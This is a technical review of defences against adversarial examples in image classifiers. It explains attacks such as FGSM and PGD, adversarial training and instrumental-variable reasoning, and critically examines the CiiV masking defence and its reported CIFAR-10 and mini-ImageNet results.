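# Instrumental-variable and causal-intervention defences against adversarial examples in image classifiers

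## Adversarial examples, confounding and instrumental variables

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong, although a person would see no relevant difference. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, neural networks that take an image's pixel values and return a label such as "dog" or "truck". Most successful defences train the network on adversarial examples. A smaller group of researchers has tried causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to distinguish causes from correlations. They hold that a classifier fails because it has learned spurious correlations between pixels and labels. They try to remove these correlations with tools such as instrumental variables, which economists developed for situations where they cannot run experiments.

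### Attacks and adversarial training

Write x for an image, y for its correct label and θ for the weights of the network. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. An attacker who knows the network looks for a perturbation δ that makes the loss as large as possible within an agreed limit:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

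Here ‖δ‖∞, the l∞ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, so each red, green or blue value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. The budget is a rough substitute for "looks the same to a person", which nobody can write down as a formula.

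*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes matter using only a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so at 8/255 the sum moves by about 96 average weights, although no single pixel has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. In the paper's experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinary network got 89.4% of adversarial examples wrong. Training on images with random noise of the attack's size reduced this only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. Several of the causal defences rely on random changes to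 the input, which are very different from changes an attacker chooses.

The attack in that experiment was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which the same paper introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and takes a single step of size ε along its sign: x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead, and after each one it pulls the image back inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their version of adversarial training (AT) around PGD, and wrote it as a problem with two players:

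minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, replaces the images with the adversarial versions and updates the weights. In a 2017 study, this produced a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly. Its robust accuracy, the same share under attack, was 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. The study's wide architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy when trained on ordinary images alone, so adversarial training made the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. The results also showed that testing against FGSM alone could overstate a defence's robust accuracy by ten points. Networks that Mądry and colleagues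 trained only on FGSM examples at this budget learned to classify those examples but had no resistance to PGD.

PGD can also overestimate a defence's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the usual loss function, whose gradient rounds to zero when the network is extremely confident. They proposed AutoAttack (AA), which runs four attacks that need no manual tuning: two improved forms of PGD, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that uses no gradients and only queries the network's outputs. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded ten percentage points.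 Croce and Hein rightly presented AutoAttack as only a minimum test.

Exploiting the peculiarities of a new defence requires an adaptive attack rather than a fixed set of attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, using everything there is to know about it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences in this way and circumvented all of them, even though almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. They concluded that this kind of test cannot be automated. For a defence with random components, the attacker needs at least expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. Without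 it, the defence may show only gradient masking, where misleading gradients stop the attack but adversarial examples still exist.

Adversarial training has held up under this scrutiny and has improved a good deal since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores robust classifiers with AutoAttack. Their average robust accuracy is 53.44%. The most robust model reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy, so the attack still makes it misclassify about 18 more images in every 100.

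### Confounding

Adversarial training makes a network more robust without explaining why it was vulnerable. Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, call it a "passive immunization" that overfits to known attacks. This criticism is fair for unfamiliar kinds of perturbation but weaker within the budget ε, because the min-max formula covers every perturbation up to that size, whichever attack produces it, as long as PGD comes close to the true maximum. Their proposal starts from the idea that the network has learned from confounded data.

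A confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. For example, economists want to know how much an extra year of school raises a person's pay. People with more schooling earn more, but ability and family background may raise both schooling and earnings. If schooling is the treatment X, earnings the outcome Y and the background variables C, the graph has an arrow X → Y, which is the effect of interest, and a path X ← C → Y, which creates a correlation even if schooling has no effect. *Estimating the Return to Schooling* (Card, 2001) gives the size of the error in the simplest case, where one more year of schooling raises the logarithm of earnings by b for everyone. In that case, as the sample grows, the ordinary regression estimate approaches b + λ rather than b, where λ measures how much earning ability rises with each observed year of schooling.

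Causal inference has a notation for the distinction. P(Y|X = x) describes the outcome among people who happen to have x years of schooling. P(Y|do(X = x)) describes the outcome if someone set schooling to x from outside, whatever each person's background. Such an intervention cuts the arrow from C to X and leaves the rest of the graph as it was. With a confounder that takes separate values c, the two quantities differ only in how they weight those values:

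P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, c) · P(c|x)

P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x, c) · P(c)

Both sums run over c. The first weights each background by how common it is among people with x years of schooling, and the second weights it by how common it is in the whole population.

The usual example of confounding in images is a spurious background. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, describe a classifier for sea turtles and tortoises. Most photographs of sea turtles show blue water, so a network that simply minimises its errors will rely on the colour blue, whereas a marine biologist would look at the feet or the shell. A picture of a turtle does not cause the animal to be a turtle, so Liu and colleagues adopt the convention that the pixels cause human annotators to choose a label. The arrow X → Y, from image to label, then makes sense, and one can ask which parts of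 the image cause the label.

There are four standard ways to estimate P(Y|do(X)). The most direct is a randomised experiment, which assigns X by chance so that C cannot influence it. If an experiment is impossible but C has been measured, back-door adjustment applies the second of the two formulas above, comparing cases within each value of C and then averaging over the population. Front-door adjustment doesn't require measuring C, but it needs a mediator M that carries the whole effect of X on Y and that C does not influence directly. The analyst estimates the effect of X on M, then the effect of M on Y with X held fixed, and combines the two. The instrumental-variable method requires neither a measurement of C nor a mediator.

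For adversarial examples, Tang and colleagues rule out the first three options, leaving only the instrument. They consider it infeasible to control the causal features of an image, and the patterns they suspect of confounding (faint textures, small edges, shadows) are too subtle to list and measure.

### How an instrument works

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a source of variation in the treatment that is unrelated to the confounders. The economist David Card used distance to a college in *Using Geographic Variation in College Proximity to Estimate the Return to Schooling* (1995). Young men in his American survey data who had grown up near a college got more schooling, presumably because studying was cheaper for them, and also earned more. If living near a college affected their pay only through their schooling, dividing the difference in pay by the difference in schooling gives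 the return to schooling. In one version of the calculation, growing up near a college was associated with about 0.32 more years of schooling and about 4.3% higher wages, which implies a return of roughly 13% per year of schooling.

The argument rests on three conditions, here with R for the instrument:

- Relevance: R moves the treatment X.
- Independence: R is unrelated to the confounders C.
- The exclusion restriction: R affects the outcome Y only through X.

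An analyst can check relevance in the data but mostly has to argue for the other two conditions, because they involve unobserved variables. In Card's study, for example, towns with colleges may also have better jobs, in which case proximity would raise earnings other than through schooling. But better local jobs should benefit everyone nearby, and Card found the gains in both schooling and earnings concentrated among men with poorly educated parents, the group most likely to have stopped school early without a college close to home. This supports the instrument but doesn't prove it valid.

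Card's instrumental estimates were 25–60% higher than those from ordinary regression, though they should have been lower if ability inflates the ordinary estimates. His 2001 review found that studies using school-leaving laws and similar instruments typically produced estimates at least as large as the ordinary ones. He suggests one possible reason is that these instruments mostly change the schooling of people for whom study is costly, and that an extra year raises their earnings by an unusually large amount. If so, an instrument measures the effect among people whose treatment it changes, which may differ from the average effect in the population.

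A small artificial example makes the arithmetic visible. Let C and R be two independent coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1. The treatment is X = C + R and the outcome is Y = 2X + 3C, so the true effect of X on Y is 2. Four cases are equally likely:

| C | R | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 7 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −7 |

Suppose an analyst sees X and Y but not C. The covariance of X and Y is (14 + 0 + 0 + 14)/4 = 7 and the variance of X is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2, so ordinary regression gives a slope of 7/2 = 3.5. That is too high by 1.5, because a large X tends to come with C = +1, and C adds to Y on its own account. Now let the analyst also see R. Its covariance with Y is (7 − 3 − 3 + 7)/4 = 2 and its covariance with X is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1. The instrumental ratio is

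cov(R, Y) / cov(R, X) = 2/1 = 2

which is the true effect. The confounder has dropped out because, averaged over many cases, it is the same whether R is +1 or −1.

Tang and colleagues motivate their defence with a linear model of the same form, but they compare outcomes for the same image under two values of the instrument, so C does not change. In the table, if C stays at +1 and R switches from −1 to +1, X rises from 0 to 2 and Y rises from 3 to 7, so the ratio of the changes is again 4/2 = 2. Card could not make this comparison, because the same man cannot grow up in two places, but a computer can process the same image under as many values of R as the designer likes.

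The example also shows how easily a small direct effect of R on the outcome can bias the estimate. Suppose Y = 2X + 3C + 0.1R. The exclusion restriction fails, and the ratio becomes 2.1, a tolerable error. But if R is also a weak instrument, with X = C + 0.1R, the same direct effect raises the ratio to 3. The error equals the direct effect divided by the strength of the instrument, and it can't be detected from the observed values of R, X and Y.

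The regression slope of 3.5 is wrong about the effect of X, but it predicts better than the true slope of 2 as long as nobody intervenes. Its mean squared error over the four cases is 4.5, against 9 for the true slope. If someone sets X independently of C, with the same spread, the regression slope's error rises to 13.5, while the true slope's stays at 9. Correlations through a confounder are useful for prediction only until someone intervenes, which an attacker does by editing the pixels of a classifier's input.

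### From fragile features to confounded ones

The causal defences build on work that was not about causality. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn real but fragile patterns in the data. The paper defines a feature as any function f that maps an image to a number and, for simplicity, considers two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for every image. Useful features that fail this second test are non-robust. They help classify ordinary images, but an attacker can perturb the images so that these features favour the wrong label.

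In one experiment, they trained a network on images whose only useful link to their labels was an adversarial perturbation. They slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog but was now labelled "cat", so the whole training set appeared mislabelled to a person. When the new labels were random, a new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for training on the original images and 10% for guessing. Accuracy was still 43.7% when every image of a given class received the same wrong label, which made the visible content systematically misleading. The perturbations must therefore have carried information about the classes that also holds for unaltered photographs.

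This is strong evidence that non-robust features exist and that networks use them, but it does not show that they account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, citing adversarial examples that another researcher built without exploiting such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another possible explanation, superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions.

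Tang and colleagues accept the finding but object that the definition is circular because it uses adversarial perturbations to identify non-robust features, then uses those features to explain the perturbations. They propose an independent description of non-robust features as confounding effects. In their example, images of the digit 1 contain many vertical edges. A network can learn to count vertical edges without learning the shape of the digit, and adding a few faint edges is far easier for an attacker than redrawing a 1 as a 7. They assume that a perturbation too small for a person to notice leaves P(Y|do(X)) unchanged. The attack must then exploit the difference between P(Y|X) and P(Y|do(X)), which is due to confounding. Such perturbations would not fool a classifier that had learned only P(Y|do(X)).

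In *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2023) repeat Card's college example and apply it to adversarial examples in a similar way, but more cautiously. They treat non-robust features as one of several possible confounders, along with excessive linearity, statistical fluctuations in the data and the frequency content of images.

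Both papers assume that fragile features are confounded, but the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues show only that certain features are predictive and easy to flip. A faint fur texture could be both and still be a genuine consequence of the animal being a dog, with no third variable behind it. This distinction doesn't matter for adversarial training, which penalises reliance on any feature an attacker can flip, but it does matter for a defence built on an instrument. Such a defence needs a source of variation that changes the image or the network's internal features, is unrelated to the confounding patterns, and affects the label only through the content. Researchers have proposed three candidates: random masks over the image, random noise in the network's features, and the shift in those features that an attack produces.

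## CiiV: random retina-like masks as the instrument

CiiV (causal intervention by instrumental variable), the defence that Tang and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses random masks over the image as its instrument. It trains the network without generating adversarial examples. Instead, it feeds the network several masked versions of each image and adds a loss term that compares the outputs.

The idea comes from the human eye. Tang and colleagues ask why people ignore the faint stripes and textures from which a network can predict labels, given that human visual systems are so much more complex. They suspect that the retina is responsible. A network receives all the pixels at once and at the same resolution. The eye's light-sensitive cells are dense around the centre of gaze and sparse further out, and the eye keeps moving, so a person sees a scene through a series of different samples. Each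 sample breaks a faint stripe into different fragments but leaves the shape of a handwritten 1 recognisable.

Reddy, Banburski and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, had already tried something similar without a causal theory. They sampled each image unevenly around a point of fixation and gave the result to a standard network. This and a second mechanism from primate vision improved robustness to several variants of PGD by up to about 30% for perturbation budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255). The fixations barely reduced clean accuracy.

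Tang and colleagues add a causal graph with four variables: the mask R, the confounder C, the image X as the network receives it, and the prediction Y. The mask adds the arrow R → X to the arrow X → Y and the confounding path X ← C → Y. X is therefore a collider, a variable with two separate causes, here R and C. A collider creates no association between its causes unless it is conditioned on, so R stays unrelated to C, and any change in Y that follows a change in R must have come through X. The graph has the same form as Card's, with the mask in place of distance to a college. Unlike Card's outcome, which was a fact about the world (a man's pay), Y is the output of the network being trained.

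### Masking and exposure

To draw a mask, CiiV picks one of nine points on a 3 × 3 grid as the centre of gaze. For each pixel it computes a score g, which is 1 at the centre and falls smoothly with the distance d. It then adds a random number u between 0 and 1 and keeps the pixel if

g(d) + u > 0.9

An earlier version of the paper gives the default score as

g(d) = ((D − d + 10) / (D + 10))^0.3

where D is the distance from the centre of gaze to the farthest pixel. The chance of keeping a pixel is therefore g + 0.1, or 1 if that sum is larger. For a CIFAR-10 image of 32 × 32 pixels with the gaze in the middle, this keeps every pixel within about ten pixels of the centre and about 80% of those in the extreme corners. On average, around 95% of the image stays visible. If the code follows the printed formula, the mask is much lighter than comparisons with the retina suggest.

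CiiV also applies a random "exposure" to the pixels, and this changes the image far more. It adds a random number between −ω and ω to each red, green or blue value v, which is on a scale from 0 to 1, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A parallel channel responds to darkness by outputting 1 if a random number between 1 − ω and 1 + ω is larger than v. The two channels imitate the retina's ON and OFF cells, which react to light and dark. CiiV repeats this N times and averages the results. The earlier version's appendix gives N = 3 and ω = 0.9 as the defaults for CIFAR-10.

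With those settings, a mid-grey value of 0.5 becomes 1 with probability (0.5 + 0.9)/1.8, or 78%, in each draw. The average of three draws can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The network thus receives only a coarse and very noisy version of the original pixel values.

A perturbation of 8/255 moves the probability of a 1 by 1.7 percentage points, while the average of three draws at mid-grey has a standard deviation of 0.24. For a single pixel, the noise is therefore about fourteen times as large as the attack. Over the whole image, the attack still outweighs the noise because its changes add up while random ones mostly cancel, as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. In a linear model with equal weights, 3,072 coordinated shifts of 0.0174 add up to about 54, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 13. The exposure step makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, and it penalises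 any feature that depends on the exact values of a few pixels.

The step from 0 to 1 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would give training and gradient-based attacks nothing to use. CiiV produces the step by dividing v plus its noise by the magnitude of that sum, and it treats the magnitude as a constant when it computes gradients. This gives the layer a usable substitute for the true gradient, although Tang and colleagues describe the layer as fully differentiable.

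### The causal loss

The coverage α of a mask is the share of the image that it leaves visible. For two masks i and j over the same image, which produce the masked images x_i and x_j, the causal loss is

L_causal = | α_j · Y(x_i) − α_i · Y(x_j) |

The loss multiplies each output by the other mask's coverage, on the assumption that a mask showing half of an object lets through half of the object's effect on the output. If only the image's content mattered, output divided by coverage, Y/α, would be the same for every mask. Setting this ratio equal for two masks and cross-multiplying gives the two products in the loss.

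The paper's linear model shows what this penalises. Let E be the effect of the complete image content on the output, and let S be the contribution of the confounder, which is the same under both masks because C does not depend on R. Then

Y(x_i) = α_i · E + S

Y(x_j) = α_j · E + S

Substituting these into the loss gives

α_j · Y(x_i) − α_i · Y(x_j) = α_i α_j E + α_j S − α_i α_j E − α_i S = (α_j − α_i) · S

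The causal effect cancels, and the loss equals |α_j − α_i| times the size of the confounding term. Suppose the two masks cover 0.5 and 0.3 of the image, the causal effect is 10 and the confounding term is 2. The outputs are 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7 and 0.3 × 10 + 2 = 5. Multiplying each output by the other mask's coverage gives 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the loss is 0.4, which equals the difference in coverage, 0.2, times the confounding term, 2. Without confounding, the outputs would be 5 and 3, both products would be 1.5 and the loss would be zero.

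The loss is also zero whenever the two masks have equal coverage, however large S is. In this model, then, CiiV learns about confounding only from pairs of masks that show different amounts of the image.

An economist would estimate the causal effect from the same numbers with the instrumental ratio, the change in the output divided by the change in coverage, which is (7 − 5)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 10. This calculation leaves the confounding unchanged. CiiV never computes the ratio, and instead changes the network that produces the outputs until S is gone. The causal loss is therefore a regulariser, a term that steers training towards some networks over others, and calling it an instrumental-variable estimate is a loose use of the phrase.

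CiiV adds the causal loss to the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, with a weight β:

L = L_cross-entropy + β · L_causal

The training objective needs both terms because a network that always output zero would have no causal loss. In the earlier version, training runs for 100 epochs, and β starts at 0.1 and increases tenfold every 25 epochs. That version draws 15 masks per image on CIFAR-10 and classifies a test image by averaging the outputs over several masks, although a single mask works nearly as well.

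The earlier version uses a different loss. It penalises the average distance between the network's internal features under each mask and their mean over all the masks, which encourages the features to stay the same whichever mask is used. Tang and colleagues justified this as a way to make the causal estimate converge with a limited number of masks. In the linear model, however, the difference between two outputs is (α_i − α_j) · E, which contains the causal effect but not the confounding term. With the numbers above, the outputs 7 and 5 are each 1 away from their mean of 6, and changing S would not change that distance. By the logic of the later loss, the earlier one therefore penalised the causal effect when it should have penalised the confounding term.

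### Features that escape the penalty

The derivation assumes that the effect of the content grows in proportion to coverage but the confounding does not. A texture spread evenly over the image breaks this assumption, because a mask that shows half of a lawn gives the network half as much grass to respond to.

Let T be the effect of such a texture when the whole image is visible. The output becomes α(E + T) + S, and the loss is still |α_j − α_i| times the size of S, so it depends on neither E nor T. If a texture effect of 2 replaces the confounding term of 2 in the example, the outputs are 0.5 × 12 = 6 and 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. The products 0.3 × 6 and 0.5 × 3.6 both equal 1.8, so the loss is zero even if the texture is entirely spurious.

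Real networks probably respond to texture in something like this way. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) examined a well-known set of test images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The texture covers the background as well as the object. They argue that this strengthens the texture's signal relative to the shape's, since convolutional networks add up local statistics over all positions. By the same reasoning, a mask that hides part of a texture should weaken its signal roughly in proportion. The proportion won't be exact in a deep network, but nothing in the loss specifically targets the texture for removal.

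The loss can also penalise good features. A network that recognised a dog equally well with 50% and 30% of the picture visible might output 10 both times. Its loss would be |0.3 × 10 − 0.5 × 10| = 2, five times the loss in the example with the confounder. Small parts of an object cause a similar problem. Whether the mask hides the feet that distinguish a sea turtle from a tortoise depends mostly on where it falls, and little on how much of the whole image is visible. The loss therefore separates features whose effect scales with visible area from features whose effect does not, which matches the distinction between causes and confounders only in the linear model.

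With masks as light as those of the printed formula, even that separation would have little effect, because coverage would be about 94% with the gaze near a corner and 95% with the gaze in the middle. If α_i and α_j are nearly equal, the loss reduces to α · |Y(x_i) − Y(x_j)|, which only penalises differences between the network's outputs for two random versions of an image. This is a sensible requirement for a robust classifier, but it favours stable features, and a stable feature may still be spurious.

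### The case for the mask as an instrument

Tang and colleagues argue that the mask meets the conditions for a valid instrument. A random number generator produces the mask without using the image or its label, so R is independent of C. The network receives only the masked image, so R can influence the prediction only through X. The designer decides how the masks are drawn, so R certainly changes X. In theory, the mask meets these conditions much more clearly than distance to a college does.

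But a mask hides pixels of a spurious pattern along with pixels of the object. If C included every misleading feature of a photograph, such as the blue water around a sea turtle, the mask would change how much of C reaches the network, and S could not be the same under both masks. Tang and colleagues therefore restrict C to fragile local patterns, which random sampling is supposed to break into fragments that a network cannot learn from. The theory does not cover large misleading features like the water.

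The restriction makes the argument more plausible, but it fits the linear model poorly. In that model, the confounding term passes through every mask unchanged and the causal loss has to remove it, whereas in the informal account the masks destroy the confounding pattern. If they destroyed it completely, S would already be zero and the causal loss would have nothing to remove.

Sampling an image from several centres has some independent support. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, a 2024 paper about networks that process an image in a series of glimpses, starts from the observation that adversarial noise is spread unevenly over the input. Glimpses from different points therefore contain different amounts of noise and can lead to different predictions. This variation would help CiiV more if its masks hid more of the image.

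The evidence that attacks work through fine local patterns is weaker. Fine patterns correspond roughly to high spatial frequencies, or rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, which early defences tried to remove with blurring or image compression. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) calls the belief behind these defences a fallacy and argues that the frequency of adversarial examples depends on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, are sensitive to both high-frequency and low-frequency perturbations. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, networks were much more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. A defence that only broke up fine patterns would therefore still leave classifiers open to low-frequency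 attacks.

Fine local patterns are not mostly spurious either. In *RAIN*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2020) shrank photographs that a classifier had labelled correctly by random sampling, then enlarged them by ordinary interpolation. The results looked the same to a person but lacked some high-frequency detail, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 81.2%. When they instead enlarged the images with a neural network that restores detail, accuracy was 93.5%. The classifier was evidently using the detail to label ordinary images correctly. Burgert and colleagues likewise found that a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. Shuffling was also the most damaging change for human viewers, though they kept 76% of their accuracy. A local pattern can be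 part of an animal's actual shape, so showing that CiiV removes the coincidental patterns instead would require a test that separates the two.

Another objection is that a light random mask carries no information about the correct label. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, analyse random changes to an input that leave the right answer the same, such as rotating a photograph of a cat. They point out that an instrument must also carry information about the outcome, a condition most textbooks leave implicit. The rotation angle carries none, since the animal is a cat at any angle. Many different functions from image to label then satisfy the instrumental equation equally well, and the data cannot identify the true one. They call such a variable "IV-like". The mask is IV-like in the same sense if the outcome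 is the correct label. CiiV formally avoids the problem by taking the network's prediction as Y, which does change with the mask, but it then measures a property of the network.

Akbar and colleagues' analysis also offers CiiV some support. They show that random changes of this kind can reduce confounding bias, without eliminating it, if the changes act on the spurious features. Tang and colleagues make a similar point informally when they discuss breaking up stripes. Claiming to reduce bias is more modest than claiming to perform a causal intervention, and easier to defend.

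### The Confounded-Toy dataset

In natural photographs nobody knows which features are confounders, so Tang and colleagues built a dataset in which they did know. Their Confounded-Toy set contains 12,000 colour images of 64 × 64 pixels, 10,000 of them for training, and each shows a triangle, a square or a circle. The shape alone determines the class. Each image also contains small blocks of colour, 4 × 4 pixels in size, whose colour is correlated with the class:

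| Shape | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Square | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Circle | 10% | 10% | 80% |

A network that relied only on the colour of a single block would be right 80% of the time. An ordinary network and a CiiV network were trained on these images, and both were attacked using PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 128/255, about half the range of a pixel value.

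The attack on the ordinary network mostly erased the coloured blocks of squares and circles. On triangles it also left visible stains, but it replaced all the blue blocks with green background. The attack on the CiiV network left the colours largely unchanged and targeted the shapes. Tang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary network had learned the confounder and that CiiV had learned the cause.

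The experiment shows that an attacker will exploit a spurious feature if the network relies on one, and that CiiV can shift a network away from one such feature. But this conclusion rests on visual inspection of the attacked images. Measuring accuracy on images whose colours pointed to the wrong class would have tested it more directly. The confounder is also easy to overcome. The shape predicts the class perfectly and the colour doesn't, so training should favour the shape once something makes the colour harder to use. And when an image contains several scattered blocks, a network that counts blue ones should respond roughly in proportion to coverage, as it would with the evenly spread texture, so the later version's loss would not penalise it. If a network trained with CiiV still ignores the blocks, the cause is probably something other than the algebra of that loss.

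Tang and colleagues show similar pictures for mini-ImageNet, a set of 84 × 84 photographs in 100 classes. The perturbations that PGD finds against CiiV contain more recognisable structure than those against an ordinary network, and they interpret this structure as causal features. It may simply be a sign of robustness, however that robustness was achieved. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports that robust models in general push perturbations towards low frequencies, which carry the coarser structure of an image.

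### Accuracy under attack

Tang and colleagues tested the later version of CiiV with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18, a common network with 18 layers. They compared it with adversarial training and with randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and combines the classifier's answers over many noisy copies. The l∞ results were:

| Defence | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
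| Randomised smoothing | 40.10% |
| PGD adversarial training | 43.18% |
| CiiV | 43.23% |
| CiiV with adversarial training | 54.21% |

CiiV matched PGD adversarial training without using any adversarial examples, which is a respectable result for 2021. But it beat randomised smoothing, which does not distinguish causes from correlations, by only three points, so plain noise can achieve most of what CiiV achieves here.

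CiiV looks most impressive when combined with adversarial training, where it gains 11 points over adversarial training alone. All of CiiV's scores need some caution, however, because its random masks and exposure also operate at test time and may make AutoAttack's gradients unreliable. The comparison also lacks the obvious control, an adversarially trained network with the same random input layer and no causal loss. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 11 points comes from the causal part. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) re-ran CiiV with an older architecture and measured only 26.33% on CIFAR-10.

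On mini-ImageNet, CiiV reached 8.73%, compared with 13.52% for adversarial training. The photographs in mini-ImageNet are larger and more varied than those in CIFAR-10 and should contain more incidental texture for a network to rely on. If confounding by local patterns were the main cause of adversarial examples, a method that removes it should do best on this dataset.

The earlier version of the paper reported much larger advantages, but they depend on how it averaged the results. It gave CiiV an "overall" score on CIFAR-10, the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under four attacks, of 62.71%, against 55.95% for randomised smoothing and 49.40% for PGD adversarial training. Under 20-step PGD in the l∞ norm, CiiV scored 38.03%, one point above adversarial training at 37.03%. Most of the advantage came from two attacks that limit the total size of a perturbation instead of its largest pixel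 change. One of them, the Carlini–Wagner attack, ran for 1,000 steps and left CiiV with 75.23% accuracy, slightly above its clean accuracy of 75.00%. An attack with full access to the network should lower accuracy, so this one probably failed because it could not handle the random inputs, and including its result in the average adds little information about robustness.

The MNIST results in that version also raise a problem for the theory. Under 20-step PGD with a budget of 32/255, CiiV reached 95.80% accuracy, adversarial training 96.97%, and an undefended network 26.12%. Tang and colleagues attribute adversarial training's good result to the digits' clean backgrounds, which leave so few confounding patterns that adversarial training can block them all. But if confounders make networks vulnerable and MNIST has few of them, the undefended network should have been fairly safe too.

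### How much the causal loss adds

Tang and colleagues trained networks with only some of CiiV's components to separate the effects of the random masking and the causal loss. On CIFAR-100, an undefended network had a robust accuracy of 0%. Masking without the causal loss raised this to 18.32%, and the complete method reached 23.05%. The masking therefore accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. The causal loss, which gives the method its causal interpretation, adds the remaining 4.7 points.

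The earlier version of the paper has more detailed experiments on CIFAR-10, which use the older loss. The sampling layer in these runs includes both the masks and the exposure step.

| Variant | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.44% | 0.22% |
| Sampling layer, no consistency loss | 72.53% | 30.87% |
| Complete method (N = 3) | 75.00% | 38.03% |
| Complete method, N = 1 | 65.58% | 41.54% |
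| Complete method, N = 5 | 76.59% | 32.76% |
| Complete method, simpler mask formula | 75.22% | 37.20% |

Here too, the sampling layer alone provides about four fifths of the gain, almost the same proportion as on CIFAR-100, although the two losses treat the terms of the linear model in opposite ways. If CiiV were robust because it removes the confounding term, changing the loss should have mattered a good deal.

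The results for different values of N suggest that the robustness comes from the exposure step. With one draw per pixel, the input is noisiest and the network is most robust but least accurate on clean images. Averaging five draws brings the input closer to the original image, which raises clean accuracy by 11 points and lowers accuracy under PGD by almost nine. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that more draws make the fragments of a confounding pattern learnable again. The figures fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that noise hides both small perturbations and ordinary detail. Widening the range of the noise has the same effect as using fewer draws. When ω rises from 0.7 to 1.2, clean accuracy drops from 77.12% to 68.59% and accuracy under PGD rises from 35.50% to 39.83%.

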